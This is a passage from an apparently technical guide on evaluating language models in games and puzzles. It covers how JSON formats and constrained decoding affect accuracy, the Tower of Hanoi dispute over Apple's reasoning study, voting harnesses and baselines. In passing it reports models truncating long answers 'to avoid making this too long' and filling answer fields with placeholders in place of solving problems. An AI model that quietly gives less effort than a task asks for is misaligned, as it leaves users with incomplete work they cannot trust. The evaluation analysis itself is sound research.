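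Their experiments, on open models with up to 27 billion parameters, also show that a constraint can contain information about the answer. In a puzzle where the answer joins the last letters of four names, they allowed only four-letter answers. Such constraints raised accuracy by as much as 17.4%, while constraints on the format alone helped less. A decoder that permits only legal moves would help a game-playing model the same way a list of legal moves in the prompt does.

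### Action first or reason first

A JSON parser treats these two replies from the key-and-door game as equivalent:

```
{"action": 1, "reason": "The gold key is one cell to the north."}
{"reason": "The gold key is one cell to the north.", "action": 1}
```

Asking for an action and then a reason sets the model a different task from asking for the reason first, because the model writes from left to right. With prompt $x$, action $a$ and reason $r$, it generates an action-first reply according to $p(a \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, a)$ and a reason-first reply according to $p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$. If the action comes first, the model chooses it without any written reasoning, and the reason can only justify a choice already made. An evaluator who reads such reasons to find out why an agent acted as it did may be misled.

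Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared the two orders on mathematics and a reasoning test, using plain-text labels instead of JSON. They put the largest drop for Qwen2.5-7B at 67%. When it had to answer first, it solved only about 23% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines all parts of its reply in parallel, scored about 55% on GSM8K in either order. That suggests that the order of generation caused Qwen's loss, and not just an unfamiliar instruction. (Another diffusion model, derived from a left-to-right one, lost much more than LLaDA, so the way a model is trained matters as well.)

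Leaving out a field for reasoning can be just as harmful. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o got 17% of hard mathematics problems right when asked for JSON containing only the answer, and 59% when the JSON also had a field for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 90% with both versions, perhaps because it worked through each problem before opening the JSON object. A model can do this when the prompt requests the format but nothing enforces it.

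The order is easy to get wrong. For example, software that sorts field names alphabetically will put "action" before "reason". The order probably matters much less for models that reason privately before they reply, since that reasoning comes before either field.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the debate about these drawbacks in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reporting that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a structured format. They compared a provider's JSON mode, format instructions in the prompt, and free answers that a second step converted into the format. Converting the answers afterwards barely reduced most models' performance. Strict formats sometimes helped with classification, and the paper reports a large gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash with JSON mode on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test.

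In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, which makes structured-generation software. Kurt's main objection was that the prompts weren't comparable. For the last-letter puzzle, one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with the fields and a worked example. Llama-3-8B then scored 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without it, whereas the original chart had shown less than 10% for JSON mode.

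Kurt also applied different parsers to replies that Tam and colleagues had saved. A strict pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, the original study's language-model parser found it in 57%, and a more tolerant set of patterns found it in 61%. For example, the strict pattern missed "The answer is AAA R" because of the space before the "R".

The fault in the JSON prompt is plain from its wording, so Kurt's commercial interest matters little on that point. The claim that constraints improve performance has weaker support, since a four-point gain on 150 questions is only six answers. The two sides also measured different things. Kurt kept the prompt fixed and switched the constraint on and off, while Tam and colleagues changed the prompt and the constraint together. Kurt's comparison therefore can't show whether asking for JSON itself lowers performance.

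### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight models and four available only through a company's interface, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were a writing test and three reasoning tests: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that requested the format, then with the same prompt and constrained decoding.

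The table shows the average results on the three reasoning tests without private reasoning. Changes are in percentage points from the free-form score.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
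| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

To test individual results, Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where two conditions disagree. If the format has no effect, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. They applied the test to 72 cells, each a combination of one open-weight model, one reasoning test and one format, and found a significant effect in 39. Requesting the format had a significant effect by itself in 36 of these cells, and constrained decoding was involved in 15, so 12 cells must have had both effects. Only three showed a loss from constrained decoding alone. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and the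 constraint lowered them by another 1.6.

Requiring a format probably hurts accuracy because it changes how much the model writes. Formatted replies were shorter than free ones in 71% of comparisons, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format changed the reply's length most. Occasionally the format helped, as when a mandatory reasoning field stopped OLMo 3.1 32B from making the low-effort guesses it gave on 16% of the logic puzzles when it could reply freely.

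Accuracy often improved when models reasoned first and formatted afterwards, as expected if the problem is doing both at once. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Private reasoning before a formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. With private reasoning switched on, each open-weight model's average formatted score on each test was at most about three points below its free-form score, and sometimes above it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps similarly within a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the format constraint on.

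The three newer closed models did no worse on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. But when OpenAI's interface forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its MATH-500 score fell by 59.4 points to 29.5%. Requesting XML without enforcing it lowered the score by only 2.7 points, and enforcing JSON did not lower it. Under enforced XML, the model had stopped solving the problems and was filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to handle enforced JSON and that this did not carry over to other formats. Anthropic and xAI enforced only JSON, so their models could not be tested for the same failure.

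Extraction errors had inflated the loss from formatting in the first results. The original scorer for MATH-500 used fixed rules, and it rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" because the answer key was "3,5,7". It wrongly rejected 10.5% of Markdown replies and 3.3% of free-form ones. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a language model that judged whether two answers were equivalent, the average loss from formatting on this test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so the original scorer had caused about a third of the apparent loss.

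Their scoring also credits correct answers in a broken format, which a game harness usually would not. Enforcing the format with constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness were independent, and a harness counted every malformed reply as a failure, the success rate would rise from about 32% to 51%. Constrained decoding can therefore make a model's benchmark score much higher even when it makes the answers slightly less accurate.

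Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcing a format can instead lower accuracy more than requesting it. On 200 grade-school problems with five random seeds, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% with free replies, 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when forced to produce it. Qwen3-8B scored 90.9%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the request helped it and the constraint lowered its score only slightly. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama, but they found a smaller effect of the same kind in SmolLM3, which lost 11.9 points on mathematics when asked for JSON and 22.8 when also forced to produce it. The request usually lowers accuracy more than the constraint does, but an evaluator can't assume this for a particular model.

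The size of the loss also varies between models on less mathematical tasks. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which is about editing text in images, free-form replies scored an average of 0.038 higher than JSON replies on a scale from 0 to 1, over 3,089 paired decisions. The gap was 0.087 for GPT-4o and 0.010 for Claude. Markdown replies scored almost as high as free-form ones overall.

### Why some models lose more

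A prompt that describes a format is longer than one that doesn't, and it may ask for more work. Fan controlled for this by writing prose instructions that asked for the same things as a detailed JSON template: the known values, the approach, a verified solution and so on. The models solved 100 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark:

| Model | Brief request to think step by step | Detailed prose instructions | Detailed JSON |
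|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by eight or nine points, and putting the answer into JSON lowered them far more. Haiku hit the limit of 2,048 tokens in 49% of its JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens it scored 84.0%, higher than its score with prose instructions, so most of its loss came from the token limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss had a different cause, since it never hit the limit and a larger one raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

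Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a limited capacity, so a format does most harm when the problem is near the limit of what the model can do. On easy grade-school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. If the same holds in games, a format would lower scores only slightly on early levels and more on hard ones, and an evaluator could mistake the larger drop for the model's inability to handle hard levels.

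This also helps reconcile Fan's results with those of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for Haiku. Their format had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. When Fan used a template with a single reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly more than it did without JSON.

The evidence on stronger models is limited. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a competition mathematics test, but this net difference of seven problems out of 133 could be chance. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test on Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service. Whatever the reason, a model that does well with a format one month may do worse with it the next.

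The largest loss came from a forced function call. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% with free replies, 51% in a JSON mode that required no particular fields, 34% with the detailed template, and 10% when it had to answer by calling a function. Fan explains that the forced call made the model return only the function's arguments, without first working through the problem in text. These replies had a median of 328 tokens, compared with 752 for free replies. Length can't fully explain the loss, because the JSON-mode replies were also short, at 436 tokens, and five times as many were right. The loss seems to depend on whether the model can reason before it commits to an answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when the harness let it reason in one turn and call the function in the next.

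An evaluator who forces a tool call on every move of a game may therefore be testing the model without visible reasoning. This matters for models that don't reason privately and for reasoning models with reasoning turned off.

### What changes in a multi-turn task

Almost all of this evidence comes from single questions. Choosing a move is often easier than solving a competition problem, so a fixed format may reduce accuracy less on each move, but an episode contains many moves and the errors compound. Requiring the model to answer with only a move can also leave it without notes, as happened to some models in ARC Prize's standard harness.

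In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) tested agents that had to look up business information with tools and report it in JSON. With tools enabled but no enforced format, all seven models used the tools in every session. When Li and colleagues also enforced the JSON format, the six open-weight models stopped calling tools, while GPT-5.4-mini still used them in every session. Some of the open-weight models returned empty fields, and one invented "Simulated Web Search Results".

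The cause was the mask. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with `<`, and the JSON grammar never allowed that character where a call would have to begin. Li and colleagues traced this through the serving software and confirmed from the raw output that the parser had not simply missed the calls. Instructing the models to use tools made no difference, nor did a setting that required a call. Letting them finish their tool calls first and enforcing JSON only on the final report restored the calls in every session. The study had only five runs per condition, but the small sample is less of a concern when the result is all or nothing and the mechanism is visible in the code. (The inspection covered Qwen's tags. Other models mark tool calls differently, so their failures may have another cause.)

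In a game where the agent has to request the board, this fault would make it play without ever seeing the position. A reader of the scores might conclude that the agent can't play.

Other tests with agents had mixed results. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), agents help people choose products over several turns. One version required the agent to use one of three typed actions each turn and to name a product feature exactly as the catalogue did. Smaller models did much worse in this version because they made up feature names, while larger models handled the format better. In *FlowMind* (2026), removing an enforced JSON format gave three of four function-calling strategies perfect accuracy, but the test used only one case.

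Enforcing a format does little to improve agents' decisions. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take orders and found that enforcement changed the share of correctly understood orders by −1.7 to +4.3 points. Only the smallest model's gain of 2.0 points was statistically significant. Verma found that enforcement made all of Qwen3-8B's tool calls readable, up from 84.5%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%.

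None of these studies compares free and fixed replies over complete playthroughs of the same game. The closest comparison, between Agentick's two presets, changed the amount of reasoning along with the format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

### Separating format failures from decision failures

Suppose a model plays the key-and-door game badly when it has to reply in JSON. The following steps, easiest first, show how much of the problem is due to the format.

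1. **Look for replies that were cut short.** Log each raw reply, the action that the parser took from it, the number of tokens and the reason why generation stopped. If many replies hit the token limit, raise it and run them again. Verma at first measured 27.2% for Qwen3-8B's free replies to grade-school problems, because private reasoning was on in that condition and used up the tokens. With it off, the score was 90.9%.

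2. **Parse the saved replies again.** This needs no new model calls. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved replies and got scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. Read a sample of the cases where two parsers disagree, because a tolerant parser can also make mistakes, such as accepting a move that the model mentioned only to reject it.

3. **Ask about the same positions in several ways.** Take a few hundred positions from the logs and request one move for each. Use a free reply, prose instructions with the same content as the JSON template, requested JSON, and enforced JSON. The differences between neighbouring conditions give the costs of the extra instructions, the format and the constraint. Full episodes are unsuitable for this step, because the positions would soon differ between conditions.

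4. **Score the moves without regard to format.** A maze solver or a chess engine can judge them. Then count the positions where only one of two conditions produced a good move. If only the free reply was right on 24 positions and only the JSON reply on nine, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.4% of the time.

5. **Let the model decide first and format later.** Have it reply freely, and use a second call to convert the reply into JSON. The second call should see only the reply and not the position, since otherwise it might choose a move of its own. If this removes most of the loss, the model could find the moves but not while it was formatting them.

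6. **Play full episodes both ways.** Compare the required format with the two-step version, keeping the model's notes and the token budget the same. This shows how much the cost per move adds up to over a game.

If the model still chooses a bad move in a free-form, complete and correctly parsed reply, the answer format isn't the cause. The model may have decided badly, or the prompt may have presented the position, the rules or the history poorly.

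## Asking for a full solution, single moves or a program

An evaluator can ask a model to write out every move in one reply, choose one move at a time, or write a program that prints the moves. In 2025, a dispute over a study from Apple showed that this choice can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models.

Most of the dispute was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player must get the whole stack onto the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $N$ disks, you move the top $N-1$ to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other $N-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $N$ disks take $2^N - 1$ moves.

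### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers swap sides on a one-line board and can only move forwards. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model gave 25 answers for each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

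The models had no tools and had to write the complete list of moves in one reply. They received no board updates between moves, so they had to keep track of the board themselves. A simulator carried out the list, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in all four puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight or more. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it got only to about move 4. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less near the size where they began to fail, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop generalizable reasoning and may face a fundamental limit.

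Failing this test doesn't by itself show an inability to reason, though many readers took the result as proof that language models can't. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a very favorable article about the study in Communications of the ACM, acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### How long a solution is

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment on the Apple study, estimates that writing a move takes about ten tokens. The table shows the length of one complete list of moves and the chance of writing it without a mistake if every move has the same chance of being right.

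| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99% per move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | about 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | about 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

The complete move list fits into 64,000 tokens only up to 12 disks, so every model was bound to fail from 13 disks up. At 12 disks, the list leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning, but the prompt instructed the models to include the complete list for any solution they considered while reasoning. A model that did this even once would run out of tokens before finishing its answer.

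The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, though, because listing the moves takes only about 4% of the allowed tokens. Lawsen acknowledges in the revised comment that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit.

Accumulated errors are a better candidate. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model has only a 36% chance of a flawless 10-disk solution.

But a constant error rate would produce a more gradual decline than the one Apple found. At such a rate, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of a flawless solution. If "nearly perfect" on five disks means 95%, the same error rate would give about 66% on eight disks, but Claude scored close to zero.

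The position of the first mistake also suggests that Claude became less accurate per move when the puzzle was larger. With eight disks, that mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. The first 31 moves of the solution move five disks to the middle peg, move 32 moves the sixth disk, and the next 31 move the five disks on top of it. A mistake at move 45 is therefore a mistake in moving five disks, which Claude could do almost perfectly when that was the whole puzzle. It may have lost track of the disks in a longer list, or put less work into each move.

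### Lawsen's objections

Lawsen's first objection is that models cut long answers short. In a replication by a user on X, a model described the pattern and stopped "to avoid making this too long". Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, makes a similar argument about the reasoning itself. Someone with five minutes for an hour's work will give an approximate answer, and Bryan says that developers train reasoning models to do exactly that. (Researchers have since used the puzzle to study this behaviour. *Lost in Context* (2026) includes Tower of Hanoi prompts in a set of tests for "context anxiety" and for how much effort a model expects a task to take.)

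An evaluator can often tell a shortened answer from a wrong one, because a list that merely stops early contains no illegal moves. Apple's data on first mistakes suggest that many of the 8-disk answers did contain illegal moves. However, a model that cut its reasoning short and guessed the rest of the list would also make early mistakes, which would fit the drop in reasoning near the point of collapse. Lawsen's explanation of the cause could therefore be right even if the moves were wrong.

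The study also filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format, which makes the effect of shortened answers harder to judge. DeepSeek-R1's reported score on eight disks was 18.2%, which is impossible with 25 answers, since four correct answers would be 16% and five would be 20%. The number of scored answers must have been different, perhaps because of the filter. Publishing how many answers were discarded, and why, would have made this easy to check.

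The second objection is that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, were mathematically impossible to solve. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

The third objection is about Blocks World, where the original prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves" but the scorer accepted any valid sequence. Lawsen notes that near-optimal solutions take linear time to find, while finding an optimal one is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in general. A model that followed the instruction could have used its tokens looking for a shorter plan when it already had one that would pass. Nobody seems to have measured how much this lowered the scores.

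Lawsen ran the experiments for the comment and let Claude Opus do most of the writing. In a later post, quoted in Kellogg's *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (2025), Lawsen says the comment was meant as "obvious satire" and admits to having "messed up" when people took it for serious research. A note on RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* corrects the outlet's earlier claim that Anthropic was the lead author, and adds that the arguments are the same whether or not the comment was a joke. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses the comment as an error-ridden joke and says Apple's result still looks basically correct.

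Marcus is right that it contained errors. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the full list again at every step, which put the limit at around seven disks and seemed to explain the whole collapse. Lawsen withdrew that assumption, and the three objections above don't rely on it. The River Crossing objection is mathematical, so its validity doesn't depend on who raised it or why.

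### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000.

This is good evidence that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, but weak evidence about reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model can recall the function from its training data. Using 15 disks also makes the test look harder than it is, since the same few lines of code solve the puzzle for three disks or 64. Lawsen adds that the budget didn't allow enough trials for a proper statistical test.

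A program and a list of moves test different abilities. A model has to know the method to write the program, but to write the list it has to carry out the method hundreds of times without losing its place, a task people normally leave to computers. Apple's revised paper defends the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That defence is reasonable if the evaluator wants to measure unaided execution. It works less well for a claim about understanding, since a student who writes a correct general procedure has arguably shown more understanding than one who writes out 255 moves.

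An evaluator who wants programs to test reasoning should change the puzzle so that the textbook function no longer works. For example, the disks could start in a random legal position, or one peg could hold at most four disks. The simulator can then check the program's output as it would a written list. Shojaee and colleagues similarly write that tools become valuable where the code for a solution isn't already known.

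### Apple's reply

In the November 2025 revision of Apple's paper, Shojaee and colleagues respond to their critics one by one. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They attribute the second change to a shift in the "puzzle dynamics", because larger groups need a boat for four, but they don't say outright that the River Crossing puzzles they removed had no solution. They add that the models already mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

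They also tested whether randomness in the replies caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with the temperature at zero, but with normal sampling it scored 18.2% at eight and failed at nine. Unlucky draws therefore can't be the only cause, but accumulated errors could still be a cause, because the model's most probable next token can be wrong too. Repeated answers to one puzzle are also nearly identical at temperature zero, so 25 of them provide little more evidence than one.

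Critics had suggested that giving models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm made no difference because the models had already learned it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. They concluded that models perform poorly even when they only have to execute prescribed steps.

The prompt doesn't quite support that description. Its pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search, in which the player tries every possible move in turn and backs up after each dead end, without being told which move is right. With two checkers of each colour, following it literally means checking many illegal moves and making 14 legal ones, six of which lead nowhere, to find an eight-move solution. Larger boards need more searching. A model that ignored this algorithm and looked for a pattern might have made the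 better choice. The recursive algorithm supplied for Tower of Hanoi, however, does determine every move.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests execution more cleanly. The puzzle always had ten disks, and only the number of requested moves varied. The disks had scrambled labels, so a memorized solution was useless, and the prompt gave a rule for finding which disk to move at each step from the step's number in binary. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. Since the puzzle's size stayed the same, the collapse must come from the length of the answer. This supports Apple's observation about execution but not its comparison between easy and hard puzzles.

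The revised Blocks World prompt no longer contains the word "minimum", though the stated goal in the main text is still to find the minimum number of moves. Apple doesn't mention the change in its list of replies.

### Shorter answers

If models fail only because the list is long, they should do better when each reply contains only a few moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each call, the model received the current position and wrote a fixed number of moves, and the next call started from the resulting position. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns in a dialogue struggled from as few as four disks, usually because they went back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

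Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure, not in the length of the output. Their results show that shorter replies aren't enough to solve the puzzle. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right across the calls, and each setting had only ten trials. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, so it would fail all ten trials almost half the time. A model that fails every trial could therefore still choose the right move nearly every time.

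River Crossing turned out very differently once every puzzle had a solution. A puzzle with $N$ pairs and a boat for $k$ people is solvable if

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k - 1.$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, the largest solvable puzzle for that boat. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one at a time, so everyone is always with their own agent. Apple therefore had a point in calling the larger puzzles unsuitable for testing planning. But Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, including the 11-move puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed, so that failure was a limit of those models and not of reasoning models in general.

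*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without their reasoning modes, on the Tower of Hanoi as a sequential decision task. The models moved one disk per tool call and saw the new position after each move, and the harness blocked illegal moves. They did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they got stuck in loops more often as the number of disks grew. With eight disks, when they returned to an earlier position, they repeated the same sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

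Since the harness showed the position after every move, losing track of the disks can't be the main reason for these failures. Perhaps writing the full list lets a model recite a familiar sequence, while a model that leaves that sequence has to work out the next move from an unfamiliar position. The prompts also contained the full history, so once a model had started to loop, its own loop was in the prompt as the pattern to continue. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain. No answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so the limit wasn't a factor.

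### One move at a time in a fresh context

Two later studies got much better results from single moves by starting every call with a fresh context. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. For each move, their system asks a model repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

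$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, about one vote in a million goes wrong, and the system has a 34% chance of finishing 20 disks. With $k = 4$, the chance rises to 99%. The system also discards suspicious replies, such as those with formatting errors. Relatively small models without reasoning were enough. The harness therefore accounts for much of the success, but the result shows that the failures in long lists don't come from an inability to choose individual moves.

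Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi, where o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. More votes don't help on those steps, just as retries don't fix an illegal move that a model makes consistently.

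This makes scores uneven across puzzle sizes. With single moves and voting, GPT-5.2 solved 100% of the puzzles with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16. An evaluator who stopped at 15 would have reported that performance collapsed. The hard steps also differed between models, so the difficulty probably does not come from the puzzle itself. Letting GPT-5.2 look eight moves ahead at difficult points raised its score to 100% with 15 checkers of each colour and 80% with 17, where the solution takes 323 moves.

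These results seem to contradict those of Su and colleagues, but the conditions differed. Pushkin and Abbé put the optimal strategy in the prompt, removed the history and used reasoning models. Removing the history probably helped, because the model couldn't continue an earlier mistake. They also compared asking for single moves with letting the model write as many moves as it could before restarting from its last position. Single moves generally worked better, but GPT-5.2 did better with the longer stretches on the larger puzzles, apparently because it could start from an easy position and carry on through a hard one.

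GPT-5.2, run at low reasoning effort, is the newest model in any of these studies. It solved much larger Checker Jumping puzzles than the models Apple tested, which failed at four checkers of each colour, but it had a correct strategy and a harness that they lacked. There is no comparable test of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Both have learned and completed long, unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so they would probably solve Apple's smaller puzzles easily. How many Tower of Hanoi disks they could handle when writing out all the moves in a single list is unknown.

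### What remains of Apple's claim

Apple's basic observation is correct. Reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions without tools, and they failed well before they reached the token limit. Su and colleagues found the same failure when they repeated the one-reply version of the Tower of Hanoi. Models also struggled to execute a known algorithm over many steps, at least in that puzzle.

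These results don't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. A model that got one move in 255 wrong scored zero, the same as a model that had no method for solving the puzzle. The same kind of model could write a correct program, and much weaker models, making one move per call and choosing it by vote, finished a solution a thousand times as long as the 10-disk one. The River Crossing failures beyond five pairs came from an error in the test, and the failure at three pairs didn't recur in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did reason less near the point of collapse, but this could reflect either a limit on what they can do or a tendency to stop early that training could change.

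### Checks before scoring

Several of these problems would have come to light before any model took the test.

1. **Solve every puzzle with a program.** River Crossing with six pairs has at most 8,192 combinations of people and boat positions, so a simple search would have shown in well under a second that a boat for three isn't enough. If the test includes unsolvable puzzles on purpose, the prompt should allow "no solution" as an answer and the scorer should accept it.

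2. **Measure the length of a correct answer.** Write out the solution to the largest puzzle in the required format, count its tokens with each model's own tokenizer, and leave ample room for reasoning. During the test, count separately the answers that hit the limit, those that stopped early but were legal so far, and those that contained a wrong move. Record the position of the first wrong move as well, since two models that both score zero may have failed at move 4 and move 250.

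3. **Compare the instruction with the scorer.** Run a shortest solution, a longer valid one and an invalid one through the scorer. If the prompt asks for the shortest solution, the longer one should lose points. If any valid solution counts, the prompt should say so.

4. **Ask for single moves from positions along the solution.** This shows whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on a few steps, which a score for the full solution can't reveal. Use fresh contexts, and test some positions again with the history included to see whether it helps or hurts.

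## Comparing a prompted model with a dedicated algorithm

A game score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random play is an easy baseline to beat. A stronger one is a dedicated algorithm built or trained for the task, such as a chess engine, a planner or a reinforcement-learning policy. An evaluator may want to know whether a general model can replace such an algorithm, or how far the model is from good play. But the two usually differ in the information they receive, their prior knowledge and their experience with the task, and any of these differences can decide the result.

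### What to match or disclose

The comparison is simplest when every method runs on the same language model. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares ways for an agent to learn from experience. It gives each method the same model, tools, memory size, number of practice episodes and access to any program that checks answers, and it allows none to learn from test episodes. It lists methods that need much more search or extra training in a separate table.

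A chess engine contains no language model to hold constant, so the list gets longer:

- Information: what each player sees at every step, how much of the past it keeps, and whether it receives the rules, the legal moves or intermediate rewards.
- Action set: whether both players choose among the same moves. Choosing "go to the key" is easier than choosing every step on the way there.
- Prior knowledge: what the player brings from elsewhere, such as the chess books in a model's training data.
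- Practice on the task: how many games or moves came before the test, and whether they included the test positions.
- Tuning effort: how many prompts or settings the evaluator tried for each player, and on which episodes.
- Computation: the cost of training and the cost of play.
- Invalid outputs: whether the player can produce them, and what happens when it does.

Computation is hard to match across methods because they use different kinds of it. *LLMZero* (2026) tests a system in which a model chooses the settings for reinforcement-learning runs, and compares it with random and grid search at a similar number of GPU-hours (hours on the processors that train models). But queries to the model also cost money, which GPU-hours don't measure. A more autonomous agent doing the same job cost 73 times as much in queries as LLMZero.

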